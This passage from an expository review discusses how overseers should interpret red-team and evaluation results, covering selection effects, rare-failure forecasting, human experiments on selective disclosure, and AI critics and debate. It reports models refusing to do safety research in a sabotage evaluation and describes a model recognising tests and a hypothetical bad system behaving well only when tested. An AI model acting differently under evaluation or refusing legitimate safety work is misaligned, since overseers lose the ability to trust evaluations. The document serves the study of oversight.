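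An overseer should also check that each attempt gave the system a chance to fail. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research and confirmed no instances of sabotage. However, two of the models often refused to do the research. Refused runs shouldn't count towards N, because a model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it.

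Kaur's reporting template for a clean result asks for most of these numbers, including:

- what counts as one trial, and exactly how many trials and failures there were
- how many outputs the tester sampled per prompt, and how strongly the results correlate
- the upper limit on the failure rate
- q₁, with the positive control behind it, and q₀
- the likelihood ratio, the ratio needed for a decision, and the strongest claim the test supports

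Kaur says that laboratories already have the data to fill it in, though across nine public disclosures only one result included exact counts of both failures and trials. Kaur's claim seems optimistic for q₀, which requires extra runs on another system.

### What each mistake would cost

The strength of evidence needed to release a system depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be. Let L be the harm from releasing a bad system divided by the harm from delaying an acceptable one. Releasing has the lower expected harm when the odds that the system is bad are below 1 to L. To justify release, the probability of a clean result from an acceptable system, divided by its probability from a bad one, must therefore be at least L times the prior odds that the system is bad.

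Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers releasing a bad system 100 times as harmful as a needless delay and starts from even odds. The clean result must favour the acceptable system by 100 to 1, which takes 915 prompts if a bad system fails 1% of the time and 92,097 if it fails 0.01% of the time. A regulator who started with odds of 1 to 4 that the system was bad would need only 25 to 1, or 639 prompts at the 1% rate.

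The same rule applies to findings. Suppose the overseer starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the system is bad and considers a bad release twice as harmful as a needless delay. The overseer should then delay only if the odds reach 1 to 2. In the example with rates of 2% and 0.5%, one finding from ten attempts raises the probability that the system is bad from 20% to 48%, so the overseer should delay. One finding from 500 attempts raises it to only 21%, so the release should go ahead. If a bad release were 100 times as harmful as a needless delay, the overseer should delay even at 20%, so neither finding would change the decision and only a strong clean result could.

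### Systems that recognise a test

A system that behaves better when it detects a test lowers q₁, and a clean result may then be worthless. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, describes UK AISI tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Recognising a test doesn't mean behaving differently in it, but suppose a bad system recognised 80% of attempts as tests and always behaved well on those. Its failure rate per attempt would fall from 2% to 0.4%, below the acceptable system's 0.5%. The clean result from 500 attempts, which seemed to favour the acceptable system by 2,000 to 1, would then favour the bad system by about 1.6 to 1.

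A positive control doesn't reveal this problem if the control system doesn't try to hide its fault. The overseer would measure a high q₁ on the control and apply it to a system whose q₁ is much lower. Longer searches don't help either, since each extra attempt has the same weakness.

More realistic tests might make a clean result better evidence of how a model behaves in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. They also had GPT-5.2 write new replies in real conversations that users had had with it. The share of these that it labelled as tests was close to the share for real conversations.

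### From tests to rare failures in use

A system will face far more prompts in use than in testing, even if it behaves the same in both. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict what will go wrong at that scale. They measure the probability that each test prompt will cause a failure, rather than just recording whether it did. For the ten prompts with the highest probabilities, they plot −log(−log p), where p is the probability of failure, against the logarithm of the number of prompts one would expect to try before finding one that bad. The points tend to fall on a straight line, which Jones, Tong and colleagues extend to larger numbers of prompts.

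When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, so it doesn't work on a red team's best attacks. The researchers also point out that a search that optimises for failures can find ones too rare to matter in practice.

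Some failures are rare even when the prompt stays the same, because a model's output is partly random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. With one answer per request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. With 10,000 answers per request, 74% got at least one. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. But the same grader flagged an answer to only 18% of the requests for another model, so grading errors probably explain only a small part of the 74%.

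Rewording a request can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. Rewording one request raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. That was the worst of 25 rewordings, so it is a selected result, but Angell and colleagues found shifts of several orders of magnitude in many other cases. Ten thousand clean answers to one wording are therefore not 10,000 independent tests of how the model handles the request.

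Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate low rates from fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then reduce the weight of each harmful answer by how much likelier the alteration made it. For example, if half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each is 5,000 times as likely as it was from the original model, the original model's rate is 1 in 10,000. Their method can estimate rates of about that size from 500 samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain the model to fail more often and estimate rates as low as one in a billion. Their typical error at the rarest levels is still large, with 95% of estimates falling within a factor of about 16 on average, and they tested only small models on simple events. Both methods need access to the model's weights, which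 outside red teams often lack.

When a dangerous task has several steps, the value of a clean result also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a published test in which an AI agent failed ten times at each of four steps. From those 40 failures, it calculates how many attempts the agent could make in real use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the answer is at least 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the answer falls to ten.

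Both figures are right only if the steps share no hidden cause. If an agent has a 10% chance at each of two steps, and the same luck determines both, its chance of completing both is 10% instead of 1%. Testing each step separately wouldn't reveal the shared cause.

Developers can fix the failures they find, so they may care more about the kinds they haven't seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind. A classic estimate of this chance is the share of sessions that showed a kind of failure seen only once. If 12 kinds have each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the estimate is 1.2%. But a developer who recalculates an ordinary 95% limit after every session, and stops as soon as it looks low enough, will too often stop after a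 run of sessions that happened to show few new kinds. The paper's limit stays valid however often the developer checks it. It covers only how often new kinds of failure will appear, so an overseer still has to ask how serious they might be.

All these forecasts depend on how well the test prompts match real use. Kaur compared two standard sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the attack prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This doesn't show that the attack prompts are unrealistic as attacks, because real attacks may not resemble ordinary queries either.

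Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared forecasts of misbehaviour with what happened after release. To make the forecasts, they took real conversations with an earlier model and had each new model write the next reply. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, these simulations predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of disallowed content that OpenAI also tests with prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, the simulations were right 92% of the time and those prompts only 54%. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the GPT-5.4 release, however, the simulations did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, and their worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

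A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If it doesn't appear, the rule of three gives an upper limit of three per million, which is 30 times the true rate. Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the conversations likely to cause failures, then correcting for the imbalance. They warn that this would still miss failures that depend on new abilities if nothing in the old conversations leads the model to use them.

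## Experiments on whether people correct for selection

An overseer who thinks to correct for selection can do it with a few lines of arithmetic. Economists and psychologists have tested whether people make this correction, mostly by showing students evidence chosen by another person or a computer. On average, people adjust in the right direction but by too little, and some don't adjust at all.

### How far people discount a chosen result

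Farina and colleagues tested their model with 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. Each student played either the advocate or the overseer for 30 rounds, with partners reshuffled at random every round. The urn with 45% A's was red and the one with 10% was yellow. The advocate knew the urn's colour, and the overseer stated the probability that it was red. Advocates earned more the higher this probability was, and overseers earned more, on average, the more accurate it was. The advocate could show K balls out of N drawn, where K was one or three and N was K, 10 or 50. Both players knew K and N. After each round, both saw the urn's colour and all N balls. The results below come from the last 15 rounds, when the players had had time to learn.

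Overseers who saw a single A gave an average probability of 0.82 when the advocate had drawn only one ball, which is the correct answer. When the advocate had drawn 50, they gave 0.64. In the model, every advocate shows the best ball, so the correct answer is 0.50. The real advocates did not always do so, and a regression in the paper implies that the best response to their behaviour was about 0.55. The overseers therefore made roughly two-thirds of the correction they should have.

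To compare all the treatments, Farina and colleagues gave each message a grade-point average, counting an A as 4, a B as 3, a C as 2, and a D or a missing ball as 1. The table shows how much lower the overseers' guesses were, for messages with the same average, than in the games where the advocate could show every ball.

| Balls shown (K) | Balls drawn (N) | Actual discount, percentage points | Best discount, given how advocates behaved | Share of the correction made |
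|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18.7 | 29.2 | 64% |
| 1 | 50 | 17.0 | 25.8 | 66% |
| 3 | 10 | 24.7 | 30.9 | 80% |
| 3 | 50 | 28.2 | 43.1 | 65% |

The overseers also gave too little weight to how many balls the advocate had to show. When the advocate had drawn ten balls, the overseers should have guessed 17.9 points higher for a message with three balls than for a message with one ball and the same average score. They guessed 8.4 points higher.

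In *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence*, Degan, Li and Xie (2023) also found that decision-makers correct too little for an advocate's manipulation. The advocate was sometimes a person and sometimes a robot. Decision-makers could still be better off with a manipulative advocate, as the theory predicts.

### How advocates choose

Most of the students who played advocates followed the rule the model predicts, "show the K highest". In the last 15 rounds, 24% followed it every time, and 56% followed it at least 80% of the time.

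A minority of advocates avoided misleading their partners. When advocates could show three balls out of 50, Farina and colleagues classed 71% as close to the model, 17% as "deception averse" and 11% as following no clear pattern. The deception-averse advocates showed their best balls when the urn was red, but when it was yellow they held back the A's and often showed their worst balls. This reduced their earnings to an average of 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those close to the model.

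A few scrupulous advocates can make selected evidence noticeably stronger. Suppose one advocate in six never shows an A from a yellow urn, while the others always find one to show among their 50 balls. The probability of red after an A is then 6/11, or about 0.55, instead of 0.50, and anything other than an A means the urn is yellow. An overseer who assumed that every advocate was ruthless would discount the evidence too much. The share of scrupulous advocates could be quite different among professional fault-finders, who may feel that raising an alarm on thin evidence is a public service.

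The overseers failed to use much of the information in the advocates' messages. When three of the 50 balls were shown, the overseers' guesses had a correlation of 0.15 with the truth, compared with 0.39 for a perfect reader of the same messages.

### Evidence that never comes to mind

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) found that the main reason people fail to correct for selection arises before they reach the mathematics. In an experiment at the University of Bonn, a computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Participants saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, and added numbers from the other side only if needed to make up three. Participants knew this rule and had to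 pass a quiz on it.

In one task, participants who had guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so the best estimate for each was 70, and the best estimate of the overall average was 110. A control group that saw a 70 in place of each missing number answered 109.8 on average. The participants who had to work out the 70s themselves answered 119.4 on average.

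Enke measures neglect on a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the average of the visible numbers. Neglect averaged 0.49, but few people consistently corrected halfway. About half of the participants used a stable method across tasks, and 87% of those either corrected fully or ignored the missing numbers entirely. Farina and colleagues likewise show that a mixture of sophisticated and naive overseers would explain their results. If real overseers are divided in the same way, applying a standard extra discount to everyone's judgement would be a mistake, because some have already corrected fully.

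Most participants could do the necessary arithmetic. When Enke asked directly what a set of numbers would average if they were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80% gave the right answer. In another version, the computer hid numbers at random, so there was no selection to correct for and participants only had to count each missing number as 100. They still ignored the missing numbers about as often. Enke concludes that many participants never thought about the numbers they couldn't see.

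People can overlook missing evidence even after repeated reminders that it exists. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students summaries of six legal disputes. In one, a union representative sued a drugstore that had him arrested for trespassing after he insisted on talking to employees on the shop floor. Some students read the background and one side's arguments, then predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. The researchers told them several times that the jurors had read both sides. The arguments added no facts to the background, so the students could easily have imagined the other side's case.

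Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, and those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. Students who read both predicted 11.3. The gap between the one-sided groups was larger when 203 other students watched actors deliver four-minute speeches in two of the cases. These students predicted 12.6 votes after the plaintiff's speech, 7.7 after the defendant's and 9.9 after both.

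Students who had read only one side were also more confident. When asked for a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes, they gave ranges 10.4 votes wide, compared with 11.1 for students who had read both sides. Their ranges should have been wider, because they faced the same uncertainty and also didn't know what the other side had argued. Brenner and colleagues attribute this confidence to the consistency of one-sided evidence, which contains nothing to raise doubts. A red-team report that contains only failures is consistent in the same way, so an overseer shouldn't take feeling sure after reading one as a sign of accuracy.

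### Reading silence

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) studied a simple disclosure game in which advocates could stay silent. The unravelling argument implies that advocates would reveal everything, but they revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many overseers were not suspicious enough of silence. On average, the advocates accurately predicted how overseers would react, and these predictions were closely related to how much they withheld.

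Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, ran a similar game. The advocate saw a number from 1 to 5, could reveal it or say nothing, and wanted the overseer to guess as high as possible. In theory, the overseer should take silence to mean a 1. But advocates revealed 1s and 2s only 16.5% of the time, and overseers who heard nothing guessed about 3, the average of all five numbers, as if silence carried no information. The published disclosure rates imply that the average hidden number was about 2.

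Farina and Leccese then gave the advocate two numbers, expecting overseers to notice an omission more easily when they could see one number revealed and the other withheld. The advocates also expected overseers to be more suspicious, so they revealed 1s and 2s 33.4% of the time. But the overseers still guessed that a hidden number was about 3.

In the urn experiment, overseers made errors of similar size in response to silence and to selection. When the advocate could have shown every ball but showed none, overseers overestimated the probability of red by 9.9 points if there was one ball and by 14.6 if there were three. When the advocate filled all the slots with balls picked from 10 or 50, overseers overestimated it by 4.7 to 11.6 points. Selection did more damage overall because it happened far more often. Advocates with one ball showed nothing about a third of the time, while those with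 10 or 50 nearly always had something good to show. A red team with thousands of attempts is like the advocates with 10 or 50 balls, so its overseer should worry mainly about selection.

### What reduced the error

The simplest remedy was to draw people's attention to the evidence they hadn't seen. Enke added an on-screen hint telling participants to pay attention to the numbers the computer wasn't showing them. Average neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.30, and median neglect from 0.50 to 0.10. Brenner and colleagues asked some of their students to rate whether the missing side's arguments were likely to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This question reduced the gap between the predictions of students who read only the plaintiff's side and those who read only the defendant's from 7.1 votes to 2.7.

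The students rated the missing arguments as only slightly weaker than those they had read. Apparently they had simply not considered the other side's case until somebody asked, rather than judging it to be bad. An overseer could add a similar question to the report form, such as how many attempts the findings came from and how the other attempts turned out. Neither experiment tested that exact question, but adding it would take almost no effort.

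Simpler evidence also reduced neglect. In one version of Enke's experiment, the visible high numbers could be awkward ones such as 104, 128 and 148, while in another they were all 130. In the tasks Enke compared, the missing numbers were always 70s, so they were equally easy to work out in both versions. Neglect was still roughly 0.25 to 0.3 lower when the visible numbers were simple. Enke's explanation is that people who are busy calculating have less attention for what is missing. A long technical report on a few spectacular failures could distract an overseer in the same way.

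The results on feedback are mixed. Jin and colleagues found that players weren't suspicious enough of silence when they got no repeated feedback, and Farina and Leccese note that the problem tended to disappear in the treatment with feedback. In Enke's experiment, participants who had learned the true answers to six earlier tasks neglected the missing numbers as much as everyone else. In the urn experiment, overseers in many of the treatments became more sceptical as the rounds went by, but the errors reported here remained after at least 15 rounds of full feedback. It may be easier to learn that silence is suspicious than to learn how much to discount an A. Real overseers rarely get 15 rounds of feedback on a system's true quality.

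In an earlier set of experiments, Enke showed participants the estimates of two others who had worked on the same task, and the participants mostly kept their own.

Hearing both sides, the remedy that courts rely on, improved accuracy only modestly in Brenner and colleagues' experiments. When students read both sides, their predictions of the share of votes were off by an average of 18 percentage points, compared with 22 for those who read only the plaintiff's side and 18 for those who read only the defendant's. With the filmed speeches, the errors were 22 points for people who heard both sides and 24 for people who heard one, a difference that could be due to chance.

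Letting the advocate show more evidence helped only when few balls were drawn. With ten drawn, the correlation between the overseers' guesses and the truth rose from 0.26 to 0.62 when the advocate could show three balls instead of one. With 50 drawn, it went from 0.23 to 0.15, which was not a statistically significant change. Requiring advocates to show as many balls as they were allowed would have achieved very little, since they already filled at least 95% of the slots whenever they had balls to choose from. Demanding ten findings from a red team that has made thousands of attempts is much the same rule.

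### When the advocate brings bad news

If people simply take selected evidence too much at face value, fault-finders' reports should mislead them in the opposite direction from sellers' claims, and overseers should think systems are worse than they are.

The urn experiment is consistent with this idea but doesn't really test it. If the red urn stands for a bad system and the students for its overseers, the overseers overestimated the danger after seeing a failure the red team had chosen to show. They also overestimated it when the red team showed nothing, because they didn't count that enough in the system's favour. But the students saw only colours and letters, so the experiment can't show how people react to a frightening finding.

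Brenner and colleagues come closer, because plaintiffs and prosecutors accuse somebody of doing wrong. Compared with students who saw both sides, those who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 1.0 vote too many for the plaintiff, and those who read only the defendant's predicted 1.8 too few. With the filmed speeches, the errors were 2.7 too many and 2.2 too few. The error did change sign, and neither direction was consistently larger. (The written cases included two custody disputes, in which the "plaintiff" was the mother, but both filmed cases were ordinary lawsuits.)

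However, even students who read both sides of the written cases overestimated the plaintiff's share of the jurors' actual votes, by 9 percentage points. Plaintiff-only readers overestimated it by 13 points, while defendant-only readers were almost exactly right, because the defendant's arguments happened to cancel the students' existing error. Whether a one-sided report makes an overseer's judgement worse therefore depends partly on which way the overseer already leans.

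In two of the eight tasks in Enke's experiment, the first number was low, so participants who guessed "below" saw mostly low numbers. Their average answers were too low, at 90.9 when the correct answer was 96.7 and 108.1 when it was 110. The average answer in these tasks was 27% of the way from the correct answer to the naive one, compared with 41% in the six tasks where the first number was high. With only two low tasks, the difference may mean nothing.

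These results suggest that people lean towards whatever evidence they are shown, good or bad. But Brenner and colleagues wrote the legal arguments themselves, and Enke's computer followed a fixed rule, so neither experiment involved a person choosing bad news to alarm somebody. Fear could make an overseer discount a red team's findings even less than the students discounted an A. If the red team has a reputation for always finding something, however, the overseer could dismiss real dangers.

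Suspicion also slows learning when the fault-finder is trying to inform rather than persuade. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) compared simulated listeners who receive true but selected statements. Credulous listeners learned quickly from cooperative speakers, but speakers trying to persuade easily misled them. Vigilant listeners got closer to the truth, even when the speaker cared only about persuading them, but took longer.

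### When the overseer does not know how long the search was

Farina and colleagues told everyone the value of N so that mistaken beliefs about it couldn't explain the overseers' errors. Real overseers, however, usually have to estimate N before they can correct for it, and they may get both steps wrong.

Being told N may also have made the students better at correcting. Instructions that mention 50 balls remind the overseer of the other 49, much as Enke's hint reminded participants of the missing numbers. A red-team report that describes three failures without giving the number of attempts contains no such reminder. If people often don't think of unseen evidence even when they know exactly how much there is, overseers probably think of it less often when nobody has told them the amount. Discounts in practice would then probably be smaller than those in the urn experiment, which were 64% to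 80% of the correct size.

The students had other advantages. They knew what share of A's each urn contained, which is like knowing how often a red team's attempts succeed against bad and acceptable systems. They also saw all the balls after every round, whereas an overseer may never see the full log of a red team's attempts.

People who oversee AI systems may correct for selection better than students playing for about $30. They have more at stake and more time, and some know a lot about selection. Enke found less neglect among participants with better school grades and among those who took longer to answer. But the effect of time was small. Taken at face value, it implies that a participant who completely neglected selection would have needed about four more minutes per task to answer correctly, and participants spent an average of 48 seconds. A professional may also read a report for an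 hour without thinking about the attempts it leaves out.

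## Experiments with AI critics, auditors and judges

AI models now do much of the work of finding faults in other models' output and some of judging how bad those faults are. Researchers can test these models more thoroughly than they can test people, because they can run the same model thousands of times on tasks with known answers.

The early experiments tested whether a model could help people notice mistakes. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tried this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), and McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises this work and reports that the critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but that critics can also make problems up. A critic that objects more readily will usually catch more real faults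 and invent more false ones, so the overseer needs to know both rates.

### What critics catch and what they invent

*PRISM* (2026) compares AI systems that write peer reviews of research papers. The most thorough, Reviewer2, found 64% of the critical flaws and 47% of the minor ones, while human reviewers found 31% and 25%. About 3.6% of the flaws Reviewer2 reported did not exist, compared with 16.2% for another system, CycleReviewer. All the invented flaws were minor.

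On these figures, a critical flaw reported in such a review deserves to be taken seriously, but a review that lists none is weak evidence that the paper is sound. If a paper has one critical flaw, Reviewer2 misses it 36% of the time, so it is only 2.8 times (1/0.36) as likely to list none for a sound paper as for a flawed one. For human reviews, the ratio is 1.5.

Models that review code make more serious accusations. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark of hardware designs, found that they rarely miss bugs but routinely reject correct designs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) analysed the reasons models gave for rejecting correct programs, and four kinds, including misreading the specification, accounted for 87.2% of them. The models mostly invented requirements or described failures that would not happen, and seldom complained about style or speed. An overseer who ignored petty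 complaints would filter out the false findings in PRISM's peer reviews but very few of these false findings about code.

*RTLReviewBench* got its largest improvement by asking for the reasoning before the verdict. It also recommends combining different models rather than asking one model repeatedly. Hit rates depended on where the bugs came from, because testing with planted bugs hid some of the reviewers' misses. An overseer who uses planted bugs as a positive control may therefore overestimate how many real bugs a critic would catch.

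Agreement among critics can be very weak evidence. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, unanimously endorsed a vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single test on the software showed that the vulnerability did not exist. False reports also take people time to check. The software project curl closed its bug bounty programme after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

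One remedy is to have a second model dismiss the false alarms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tested three systems, all using GPT-5.5, on 200 warnings about possible bugs, of which 40 were real. In BugLens and Codex, the model decides which warnings to dismiss. In EVIDENT, the model only builds a small test program for each warning, and a conventional analysis tool makes the decision. The last column is calculated from the counts.

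| System | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) | Share of remaining warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 41% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 44% |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 38% |

The three filters give the overseer lists of similar quality, but two of the lists are missing at least a third of the real bugs, and the overseer could not tell this from the lists alone.

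### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic can help a weak model judge the work of a stronger one. The strong model answers a problem and argues for its answer. In the baseline, called consultancy, the judge sees only this answer and argument. In the debate, the strong model also plays a critic, which says whether it agrees with the answer and argues for its view. The judge then rules the answer correct or wrong. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 abstract reasoning puzzles. The judge could see each problem in full, which makes this a harder test for debate than many earlier ones, in which the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge.

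They scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge that gives nearly everything the same verdict. For the verdict "wrong", the F1 score is

2a / (2a + b + c)

where a is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects, b the number of correct answers it rejects, and c the number of wrong answers it approves. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for "correct". If 70 of 100 answers are correct and the judge approves them all, it is 70% accurate, but its two F1 scores are 0 and 0.82, which average 0.41.

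Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked something out for itself.

| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
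| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The small changes in the last two rows could be due to chance. The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, because the judge then did better without a critic. The three pairings that improved therefore gained between about 7 and 16 points. In those three, judges with a critic approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected correct ones about as often as without one. The critics themselves mostly erred by approving wrong answers, whereas the code reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* mostly erred by rejecting correct ones.

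Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In the two pairings where it didn't help, the critic was no better than a judge that had seen only the answer. Those judges also stopped checking once the critic had given its opinion, and tended to summarise that opinion as if it were testimony. Both problems appeared in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis.

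In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, yet two pairings gained nothing. This simpler measure therefore did not predict which pairings would gain. The overseer has to compare the critic with the judge, which requires a set of problems with known answers.

In the three pairings that improved, judges that saw the critic scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. An overseer could therefore have got about the same accuracy on these tasks by adopting the critic's verdict. A judge that checks the verdict might give some protection against a critic that lies, but the experiment didn't test that.

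Rebuttals made little difference to the verdicts. In the three successful pairings, judges who read only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate 94% to 99% of the time. On the code tasks, consultancy still did worse than debate when a second consultant argued independently for an answer, so the benefit of debate didn't come just from giving the judge more to read. A single independent check was enough here, although the theory of debate relies on successive rounds to narrow a dispute until the judge can settle it. Elasky and colleagues measured only verdicts, and rebuttals might still be useful for training models.

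### When the critic has to attack

The critic in these experiments was free to agree, whereas a red team is usually told to find fault, and this changes how much evidence an objection provides. Suppose, hypothetically, that a critic who is free to agree objects to 80% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. An objection is then 8 times as likely when the answer is wrong as when it is correct, and agreement is 4.5 times as likely when the answer is correct as when it is wrong. If the same critic must attack every answer, the fact that it objected is not evidence either way. The judge can learn only from the objection's content, but two of the five judges in the study did much less checking of their own once a critic was involved.

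In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 were assigned opposite statements about little-known technologies such as mirror life, so one of them always had to defend a falsehood. Human judges chose the statement they thought was true, read the debate, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single advocate argued for an assigned statement, which was true in half of the runs, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

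The comparison between the two formats is less clear than it looks, because the debate group started ten points lower and finished only nine points higher. A weighted vote among several human judges did better than individual judges, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

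Results for model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may have been due to chance. These models had far more knowledge of the topics than the people did, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy. When panels of similar models discussed a case, judges in the minority abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

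*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of letting models concede. It used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. A weaker model judging them was right 49.2% of the time when each had to defend its first answer for five turns, and 62.1% when they could look for the point in dispute and change their minds. It was right 57.0% of the time when it saw two independent explanations with no exchange between the models. Neither model was told to attack an answer it believed, so the experiment understates how artificial a compulsory critic can be.

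In the cooperative version, the two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then almost always accepted their answer. If the judge had known which model in each pair was stronger, always following that model would have been right 64.6% of the time.

Concessions turned out to be poor evidence. Jiang and colleagues report how often each model kept or changed a right or wrong answer during a disagreement, and the figures below can be calculated from their results.

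| Model | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer | A concession favours "was wrong" by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% | 1.0 to 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% | 1.1 to 1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% | 1.2 to 1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% | 1.8 to 1 |

GPT-4o conceded to its opponent almost every time, whether or not the opponent was right. An overseer who takes a model's admission of a fault as confirmation that the fault is real would learn nothing from GPT-4o's admissions and little from those of the other models.

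How readily a model gives in to pressure also depends on the subject. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) found that models under pressure abandoned correct answers on 30.1% of causal reasoning tasks but only 2.1% of mathematical ones. GPT-3.5 gave up correct causal answers 14.8 percentage points more often when the tone was authoritative rather than polite, and it corrected no more of its errors. But in mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with 98.0% of answers right under a firm auditor, compared with 94.4% under a polite one. These models are old, and newer ones may be better at keeping correct answers under pressure.

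The results also depended on which model graded the responses. For the same set of responses to the causal tasks, the measured share of correct answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned was 17% with GPT-4o as grader and 33% with GPT-5.2.

### Judges that hear both sides and report one

Adding an opposing advocate can't help if the judge leaves half the evidence out of its verdict. Xu (2026) studies this failure in *Cherry-pick Override*. One of the test claims is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes the claim for healthy people but adds a qualification about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models ruled the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96, although it could have chosen "conflicting" as its verdict.

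Xu then gave four newer models 150 claims that the dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. Even when instructed not to give one-sided verdicts and shown three worked examples of the "conflicting" verdict, the models gave one-sided verdicts on 21% to 48% of the claims. With neutral instructions, they did so on 59% to 64%.

Xu had each model list the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. The two proprietary models still gave some one-sided verdicts, but in most of those cases they had listed evidence against the verdict (18 of 27 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 23 of 33 for Claude Sonnet 5). The proportion was lower for two open-weight models, at 27 of 58 and 13 of 37.

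Writing the list helped somewhat. Without it, GPT-5.6 Terra gave 44 one-sided verdicts and Claude Sonnet 5 gave 45. An overseer learns more from the list than from the verdict alone, and can check whether the verdict matches the list.

The three-model panel's confidence scores were little help in spotting bad verdicts, averaging 0.90 when it wrongly took a side and 0.93 when it rightly did. Majority voting hid some of the conflict. In 13 of 27 one-sided verdicts, two models outvoted a third that had not taken a side. Treating a single vote for "conflicting" as decisive cut the panel's one-sided verdicts from 18.7% to 10.0%, but accuracy on clear-cut claims fell from 78% to 67%.

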